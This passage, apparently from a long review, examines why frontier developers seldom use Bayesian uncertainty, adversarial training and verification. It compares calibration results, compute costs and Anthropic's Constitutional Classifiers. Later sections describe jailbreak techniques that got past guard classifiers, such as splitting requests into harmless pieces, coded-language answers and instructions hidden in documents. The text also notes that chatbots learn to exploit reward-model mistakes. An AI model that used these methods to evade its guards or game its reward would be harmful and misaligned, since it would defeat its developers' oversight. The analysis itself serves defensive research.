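Statisticians call the last column the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the measures of epistemic uncertainty for ensembles. Mutual information measures only how much the models disagree, so it is close to zero when two models both give a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong answer.

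### Four ways to approximate the integral

A modern network has millions or billions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Researchers approximate it by averaging over a few networks, and the methods differ mainly in how they obtain those networks.

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest to add. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the same input through the network several times and average the results. They showed that one can interpret this as a rough approximation to the posterior.

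A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each run tends to end in a different region of good weights, so the networks can differ in more meaningful ways than copies of one network with parts disabled, but every member requires a full training run.

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. The curve's width depends on how sharply the loss rises when a weight moves. For a single weight, the variance is 1 divided by the curvature of the loss, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. With P weights, the curvature is a P × P table. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing that table at four bytes per number would take almost 200 million terabytes, so researchers keep only part of it or compress it.

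Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest approximations. It simulates a particle that moves through the space of possible weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. If it runs long enough, the points it visits are samples from the true posterior. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the method on 512 of Google's specialised AI processors and recommend it only as a research tool.

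### Doubts about the posterior itself

These methods assume that a closer approximation to the posterior gives better predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested the assumption on a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures and one for film reviews. They sampled from the family of distributions

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

where U(θ) is low for weights that the data and the prior both favour. T = 1 gives the true posterior. A lower T sharpens it, much as if the training set contained 1/T copies of every example. At T = 0.1, the data count ten times over.

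The true posterior (temperature T = 1) predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training, but sharpened, "cold" versions (T < 1) did better. On images, the gains appeared below T = 0.1 and persisted down to 0.0001, while on reviews the best values lay roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues then searched the literature and found that many successful Bayesian neural networks had used some form of sharpening, occasionally by mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, and of no publicised industrial use as of early 2020.

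Izmailov and colleagues used much more compute for sampling and came to a different conclusion. Their networks beat both standard training and deep ensembles at T = 1. They attribute most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which they left out. Augmentation trains a network on flipped or cropped versions of each picture, which makes it unclear how much independent evidence the data contain.

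The explanation is probably incomplete. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation (the selection of examples for a dataset), data augmentation or the prior alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning that it captures less of the pattern in the data than it could. Being closer to the posterior is therefore not enough reason for a developer to choose a Bayesian method, which has to be tested like any other.

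### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs?

The most relevant test is whether confidence drops when the inputs change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 paper by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google, compared several methods on increasingly corrupted data. Calibration got worse for all of them, and deep ensembles generally held up best.

The comparison also included temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This constant is unrelated to the T of cold posteriors. If two labels have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98 per cent. Dividing the scores by 4 lowers that to 73 per cent but does not change which label ranks first. A developer chooses the constant that gives the best probabilities on held-out examples. This works well on similar data but less well when the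 data change, because the right constant for clear pictures may be wrong for blurred ones.

Wilson regards a deep ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average, so he disagrees with the many readers who took the result as a defeat for Bayesian methods. The ensemble covered several regions of good weights, while the rival methods in the comparison explored only one. He adds that the ensemble used far more computing power, and that the single-region methods might win with equal budgets. The sampling experiment gives his view some support. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles came closer to their reference samples than standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

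In the same experiment, the carefully sampled networks were good at noticing unfamiliar kinds of input, but their predictions on shifted versions of familiar inputs were surprisingly poor. A good approximation to the posterior may therefore help a system recognise when to hand over to a person, but make it worse at handling a noisy picture by itself.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

Researchers have had to shrink the problem before applying Bayesian methods to large networks. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán Cabiscol (2024) applied a Laplace method to an image network with 25 million weights, and believed this was the first time it had been done at that scale without treating some weights as independent of each other. A language model with 7 billion weights is 280 times larger.

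Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, offers a way to shrink it. It is a cheap method of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. A Bayesian adapter estimates a posterior over only those 65,536 numbers.

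In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) combined LoRA with the Laplace approximation. They suggested that earlier Bayesian language models had not caught on because most of that work concerned pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Bayesian pre-training takes a lot of extra computation, and large models are already reasonably well calibrated after ordinary pre-training. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often makes models overconfident, so Bayesian methods can help more there.

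The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. After ordinary fine-tuning on Winogrande-small, a set of common-sense questions with two possible answers, Llama 2 was right 67 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 31.2 points. If all of the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was almost 99 per cent. The Laplace adapter reduced the error to 2.1 points at the same accuracy, while an ensemble of three adapters reduced it only to 24.7.

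That comparison allowed no held-out data, which temperature scaling needs. When Yang and colleagues set some aside, the contest became closer. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, compared their own method with these results. It places a more flexible distribution on the adapters and learns it during fine-tuning. The calibration errors, in percentage points, are for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

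| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.8 | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.5 | 25.6 | 8.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Laplace adapter | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.7 |

Lin and colleagues report a reduction of up to 84 per cent, from 30.8 to 4.9. Temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, achieves a 58 per cent reduction on the same questions. It also beats both Bayesian methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

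The advantage is clearer on longer answers. On competition mathematics, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the calibration error of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from 8.96 to 6.32 points, while accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent. Temperature scaling lowered the error only to 8.94. The model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it is effectively smaller than its total size suggests. Bayesian-LoRA also needs several passes through the model for each confidence estimate, which takes about 2.8 times the usual computation with four samples.

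None of these methods fully fixes calibration on unfamiliar questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on elementary science questions and tested it on law. The Laplace adapter reduced the calibration error from 35.2 to 24.7 points, but only 37 per cent of the model's answers were correct, so it would still have badly misled users.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the standard tests can show a benefit from Bayesian methods. Many of these tests leave little room for fine-tuning to improve the model. A Qwen3 model, for example, answered 91.2 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8 per cent after. On another test, temperature scaling was competitive with the best Bayesian adapters at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Larger models were also better calibrated to begin with. As the amount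 of fine-tuning data for one model increased, all methods came to give similar results, as one would expect if the posterior narrows.

The Bayesian adapters did help in other settings. They were better calibrated when training data was scarce. When noise obscured medical images, they assigned lower confidence to their wrong answers, whereas ordinary adapters remained highly confident. Temperature scaling also did well on this test. The clearest gain came in active learning, where the model chooses which examples people should label next. The Bayesian adapters selected the ten examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty each time, and most of them gave better probabilities after training on the same number of labels.

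Newer methods make the posterior even smaller. ScalaBL, one of the adapters in the benchmark, estimates a distribution over only r numbers per adapted matrix, where r is the rank. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch whole rank components on and off, rather like dropout, and report excellent calibration without loss of accuracy.

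Fixing the original weights W₀ makes the calculation feasible, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty that a user of a general chatbot would care about. The samples differ only in the adapter, so they capture uncertainty about the adaptation and not about what the model learned in pre-training. If W₀ encodes a false claim about history and the adapter has nothing to do with history, all samples will tend to repeat the claim. Calibration scores on a fine-tuning task may not measure this missing uncertainty.

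### Different wordings, same fact

In a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to one letter. A free-form answer has no single probability like this, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model answers ten times that the capital of Australia is Canberra, with different wording each time. If each wording counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even though all ten answers state the same fact.

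Farquhar and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, sets out the calculation:

1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model.
3. Let p_k be the share of answers in group k, and compute H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

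The ten Canberra answers form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. If six answers say Canberra and four say Sydney, again in ten different wordings, the ordinary entropy is still 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy rises to 0.97 bits. Only semantic entropy therefore distinguishes the confident model from the doubtful one.

Semantic entropy catches one type of error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the target as confabulations, a subset of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Confabulations are arbitrary, so they change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0 and the method misses the error.

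High semantic entropy can also be harmless. A well-informed model asked to name a French city may give ten different correct answers. Disagreement between several models can in principle distinguish ignorance from a question with many good answers, but semantic entropy can't, because it comes from one set of weights. The survey of foundation models describes attempts to separate the two without a posterior, for instance by clarifying an ambiguous question in several ways and checking how much uncertainty remains.

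Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. A developer could run such a probe on a single answer, but the probe may become unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

### What developers use instead

Pre-training encourages a model to predict probabilities that match actual frequencies, without any Bayesian methods. If a certain word follows a phrase 70 per cent of the time, and the model gives it probability p, the average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, so a higher or lower probability increases the loss. Later training often has different incentives. If people reward the answers they prefer, the model can maximize its reward by always giving the most likely answer, and its probabilities stop reflecting how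 often it is right.

Frontier developers have observed both effects. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. A model trained to predict whether it would know an answer did fairly well, but its calibration was worse on new kinds of task. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues cite that report as a reason to apply Bayesian methods to fine-tuning.

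Users seldom see these probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is or ask it the same question several times. Samplawski and colleagues call such "black box" approaches the most popular. They are often effective and work on any model that answers questions. However, a stated confidence such as "80 per cent sure" is also text the model generates, and it is only as reliable as the way the model was trained to produce it.

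Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, look for the cause in grading. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* they point out that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. They propose to announce a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points:

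- A model that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should decline to answer.
- A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

This rule requires a reasonably accurate estimate of the model's reliability, but not a computed posterior. Frontier developers have therefore kept the aim of Bayesian uncertainty estimation, a system that withholds answers when it is too uncertain, but pursued it through training and tests.

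### The case for keeping the posterior

Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning more than ever. They say the field's focus on accuracy with huge datasets has hidden the strengths of Bayesian methods, which include learning from little data, adapting to new situations and estimating uncertainty. They accept that computing posteriors for very large models is a serious obstacle, and suggest combining these models with smaller Bayesian parts. The adapter results fit this suggestion fairly well, since the gains there came in learning from scarce data and in choosing what to learn next.

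Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives the posterior a much larger role. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Developers could use the system to do research or to block another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high.

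Averaging over theories is useful in a guard. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 95 per cent implies that an action is harmless, while one with 5 per cent implies an 80 per cent chance of harm. A guard that used only the more probable theory would allow the action. The average risk is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, so a guard that averaged over both theories and had a limit of 1 per cent would block the action.

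The dispute about cold posteriors does not carry over directly, because this posterior is over theories rather than network weights. But the guard's reliability depends on how well it approximates the posterior. If the system never generates the theory under which an action is harmful, the average omits that theory, and the guard outputs a low risk estimate with no sign that anything is missing. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. This work came from outside the frontier developers, so it does not count as adoption by any of them.

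### Reward models: a partial adoption

Developers have used a method related to deep ensembles in the reward models that train some released models. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Using several reward models can make this harder. Suppose three of them score an ordinary answer 8, 8 and 8, and a strange one 14, 9 and 4. The first model would rank the strange answer higher, and so would the average, which is 9. A developer can instead use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, so that the ordinary answer ranks higher. This treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, as in the Bayesian approach. It fails when all the reward models make the same mistake, which is likely if they started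 from the same pre-trained model and were trained on the same human ratings.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method that needs less compute, called WARM (weight-averaged reward models, 2024). They fine-tune several reward models from the same starting point and average the weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The method builds on work close to Bayesian deep learning. Izmailov and Wilson worked on averaging weights along a single training run in 2018, and later used information from such runs to approximate posteriors. Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025), a family of downloadable models, lists an improved version of WARM among the methods used in the final training phase.

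Weight averaging for reward models therefore counts as used, at least for Google's open models. It adopts the Bayesian idea that several solutions are more reliable than one, but it doesn't provide an uncertainty estimate, because the merged model gives only one score and there are no others to compare it with. Averaging may reduce mistakes on unusual answers, but the resulting score doesn't show which answers are unusual.

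## Does compute cost explain it?

Researchers often attribute the limited use of these methods to the computation they require. Chen and colleagues call adversarial training "currently impractical" for large models. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) gives computation as the main reason people rarely build ensembles of large pre-trained networks, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) notes that Bayesian approaches often require significant computation.

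The compute-cost argument is that frontier developers leave these methods out because they multiply the cost of training or running a model, and developers already spend about as much on a training run as they can afford.

### The multipliers

Each step of an adversarial search requires a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with a K-step search takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. In its experiments, a CIFAR-10 image classifier took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step search, 6.9 times as long, compared with the predicted factor of eight. The formula can underestimate the total because a network trained this way may need more passes through the data before it stops improving.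 *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts the total at up to nearly 100 times the normal training time.

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train as one network, and each prediction takes M forward passes, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind recommend five networks as a default. They proposed ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which were slower to train and harder to implement.

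Methods that follow the posterior more closely need much more compute. Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 processors, and up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample, for networks as small as a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. The Laplace approximation needs less compute, but Antorán Cabiscol explains that the compute for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of weights (or of the amount of data). Doubling the number of weights takes eight times as much compute, so he used approximate sampling instead.

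With randomized smoothing, most of the computation happens after training. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one graphics processor to certify a CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for a larger ImageNet image. An operator can certify a test set once and then use far fewer copies to classify each new image. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of the images, compared with 1 per cent when it used 10,000 copies.

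### The same multipliers at frontier scale

Developers no longer publish how much compute they use to train their largest models, and there is no estimate for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4. The table applies the multipliers to a training run of that size.

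| Method | Multiplier | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Seven-step adversarial training, whole run | 8 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Seven-step adversarial training, final 1% of the run | 1.07 | 5.35 × 10²⁶ |
| Ensemble of five full models | 5 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| One posterior sample, at 10,000 passes through the data | 10,000 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The last row treats the original run as a single pass through the data. The increase it shows rules out full Bayesian sampling for any developer. A fivefold or eightfold increase is physically possible, but the same money could buy a more capable model. For example, eight times the compute could train a model about 2.8 times as large on 2.8 times as much data.

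The multipliers matter much less if the developer applies a method only at the end of training. Adding a seven-step search to the final 1 per cent of the run increases total training compute by 7 per cent. Training five full models takes 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but five small adapters on one shared model need little compute. If fine-tuning each adapter took 0.1 per cent of the original run's compute, all five would take 0.5 per cent. Each answer would still need five passes through the model.

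There is some evidence that late adversarial training can work. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, replaced the early phase of adversarial training with ordinary training and cut the total time by a factor of up to 2.5 without losing accuracy or robustness. That is far from showing that 1 per cent is enough, because if adversarial steps take eight times as long as ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction still leaves about 31 per cent of the steps adversarial. The best evidence for language models is R2D2, which added a 16-hour adversarial phase to an existing model, though a small one.

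The 7 per cent figure also assumes a gradient search, which works on pictures or on a language model's embeddings. Searching through real text takes far more computation. Suppose one attack takes 3,000 evaluations of the model. An evaluation needs only the forward pass, about a third of the computation in a training step on one example, so the attack takes as much computation as 1,000 such steps. Attacking every example in the final 1 per cent of training would then take ten times the computation of the entire run. Attacking one in a thousand of those examples would add 1 per cent. For text, the added computation therefore depends mainly on how many new attacks the developer wants.

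### Where more money does not help

Formal verification doesn't multiply compute by a fixed factor, because the worst-case number of cases doubles with every undecided unit. If checking each case took one operation, a compute budget the size of Grok 4's would cover all the cases for at most 88 undecided units, and a budget ten times as large would cover 92.

Good verifiers skip most of these cases, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, exact methods worked only on networks trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Bound propagation takes less compute, but its bounds are often too loose to prove anything about deep networks. A developer could free up enough compute for adversarial training or an ensemble by training a smaller model. With today's tools, no realistic amount of compute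 would produce a proof about a frontier model's behaviour, so the obstacle to formal verification is the mathematics of the problem more than the available compute.

### Costs that developers accept

Developers have accepted large increases in computation when they brought a benefit. Many models released since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer generates 26 times as much text as one that answers directly. That is a larger increase than running five ensemble members or the ten copies in the SmoothLLM example.

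Training compute has grown in a similar way. When xAI released Grok 4, it said it had run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, at the scale of pre-training. If that means about as much compute as pre-training, xAI was willing to roughly double its training compute for better reasoning.

These examples do not show that budgets are unlimited. Customers pay for reasoning because it gives them better answers, and they can turn it off for easy questions. A defence against attacks gives most users no visible benefit, and it has to cover every request because the operator can't know in advance which ones are attacks. A fairer comparison is therefore with extra compute that developers accept purely for safety.

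### Constitutional Classifiers

Guard classifiers are such a cost, and Anthropic has documented its own in unusual detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them as follows:

1. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
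2. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these texts and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. The researchers fine-tuned two language models on the results. One screens the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimates at every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

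The third step resembles the search in adversarial training, but its results train the guards and leave the main model unchanged.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,700 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of their 113 reports contained even half the normal detail on all ten. But the first version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

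For the second version, the researchers used a smaller model for the classifiers and expanded the list of permitted topics. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests on chemical weapons questions, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to below 5 per cent.

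Automated tests provide little evidence of how well a guarded model resists determined human attackers. Anthropic invited the public to attack one in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still introduced classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### How the overhead fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system's earlier overhead and refusal rate limited how far it could be deployed. Compute therefore did matter to Anthropic, but the company responded by reducing how much the method needed.

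The researchers also had to defend against two kinds of attack. In one, attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the main model put back together. In the other, they made the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. Such attacks make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. The difference between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

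To fix this, they used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50 per cent more compute than the older pair, so they arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one that uses three times as much compute. If it passes on 10 per cent, the total compute is 1/3 + 1/10, or 43 per cent of what it would take to run the larger classifier on everything. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one only triggers a second check.

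In the final version, the small classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many. During training, they average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not raise an alarm. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

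| System | Compute, relative to the older pair | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute column compares the systems with each other, not with the main model. If the older pair still added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the main model, the newest system would add less than 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models they guarded had changed in the meantime.

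The reduction in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between tests. No participant found a jailbreak that got the newest system to answer all eight questions with at least half the normal detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

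### Cheap versions of the academic methods

If compute were the whole explanation, developers should have adopted the academic methods once researchers had made them efficient. Researchers had done this for adversarial training on images by 2019. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that updates the weights also gives the gradient for the picture with almost no extra computation. Their method uses each batch of pictures several times in a row, updating both the weights and the attack each time, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The network correctly labelled 46.8 per cent of attacked pictures, against 45.8 per cent after adversarial training with a seven-step attack.

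*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used a single search step from a random starting point, which doubles the computation needed for each pass through the data. With other standard ways of speeding up training, the network took 12 minutes to train and reached 46.1 per cent accuracy under attack. Seven-step training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7 per cent. With single-step training, accuracy under attack fell to zero when the search started from the unaltered picture or the step was too large.

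A single-step adversarial search on embeddings, used only during the final 1 per cent of a frontier training run, would add about 1 per cent to the run's total compute. No public document shows a frontier developer using one on a flagship model, but developers may not disclose their training methods, so this is weak evidence that none has.

The evidence is stronger for certificates, which a developer would have good reason to advertise. If a guard classifier adds 1 per cent to running costs, smoothing it with 100 copies of the input would double them. But erase-and-check, which removes up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, needs only 21 runs of the filter. At 1 per cent each, these would add 21 per cent, slightly less than the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured for their own classifiers. Anthropic was thus prepared to consider an overhead of this size for a guard without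 any guarantee, but no frontier developer is known to have accepted it for a certificate that covers only added tokens.

Some Bayesian uncertainty methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout and small adapters, also need little compute, but temperature scaling needs even less and often performs about as well.

### Cheaper substitutes

Developers compare a method with other ways of getting the same protection. Against jailbreaks, one alternative to further adversarial training of the main model is a guard classifier. Anthropic, for example, can retrain its classifier when a new attack or danger appears, without changing the main model. Adversarial training may also make the main model less useful, and the developer has to repeat it for every new model. A developer may therefore prefer a guard classifier even to a method that adds only 7 per cent to training costs.

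Anthropic's newest classifiers include a small ensemble, used to catch harmful answers rather than to report how uncertain the model is. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe with a larger classifier, citing Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone and did better than a pair of separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The researchers chose the combination's weights on the test data, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high. Running five copies of a frontier model would have taken five times as much compute, whereas the probe adds almost none.

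Cost relative to benefit explains more of the evidence than cost alone, but it is harder to refute, because almost any decision against a method fits the claim that its benefit was too small. The explanation needs an independent reason why the academic methods would protect a language model less than their results on images suggest. Compute prices can't provide that reason, because a defence against changes that attackers don't make isn't worth buying even if it is cheap.

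## Do mismatched threat models explain it?

Robustness certificates and adversarial training on images protect a model against small changes to a given input, but someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. According to the threat-model argument, developers neglect these methods because they don't protect against most of the attacks that matter.

Mismatched threat models do not explain the low uptake of Bayesian uncertainty estimation. The method assumes no attacker and is meant for unfamiliar data, which language models often receive. The mismatch only partly explains the low uptake of formal verification. An engineer may choose any set of inputs for a proof, but current verifiers could not handle a set as large as "all prompts".

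### Why the ball suited images

If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, an image classifier should answer "dog", so that answer doesn't count as a successful attack. Researchers therefore needed to limit attackers to changes that keep the correct answer the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for allowing only small changes. Researchers assign the original picture's label to every picture within the limit (the "perturbation ball"), so a program can measure robustness without anyone looking at the altered pictures.

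A ban on certain outputs has a different form. If y is the correct label of a picture x, and H is the set of forbidden answers, the two requirements are:

- for images, f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- for forbidden answers, f(x) ∉ H for every x

The second requirement has no starting point x and no distance ε. Rando and colleagues likewise argue that a harmful answer should never occur, whatever the prompt, so there is no meaningful bound to place on the attacker. One could still draw a ball around a particular prompt, but it would contain only a tiny fraction of the prompts the requirement covers, and an attacker would have no reason to stay inside it.

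### A warning from 2018

Some researchers doubted that the ball described real attackers even for images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them gave the attacker a randomly chosen picture and permission to change it slightly. The critics included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to found the field. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

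| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes no person could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to escape a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam or malware |
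| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The usual example in the papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. The ball also matches poorly with what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance, but it changes many colour values greatly.

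They then tested a classifier for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had hardened with adversarial training, and which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0 per cent. In another test, drawing a line across the picture in a random direction caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

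An attacker may succeed without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes mistakes on ordinary pictures more common.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh this. He argued that it also matters whether errors are easy to find and to repeat, and that developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. Let p be the share of pictures that come from attackers who follow the usual rules, and assume that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. With the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the hardened network is then more accurate overall if

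87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p > 95.2(1 − p)

which requires p to exceed about 15 per cent. For a different hardened network, the paper gives a threshold of 7.1 per cent. Few services receive that many attacks of one particular kind, though a single success can do far more harm than an ordinary error.

### What the ball leaves out

A user who wants a forbidden answer does not need to be stealthy, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* notes. Such a user, or someone attacking through the material a model reads, has at least four options that no small ball covers:

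- They can rephrase a request or present it as fiction. Its purpose stays the same even if every word changes.
- They can spread it over several turns, so that each message looks harmless. A ball around one message does not describe a conversation.
- They can hide instructions in a document that the model reads on someone else's behalf.
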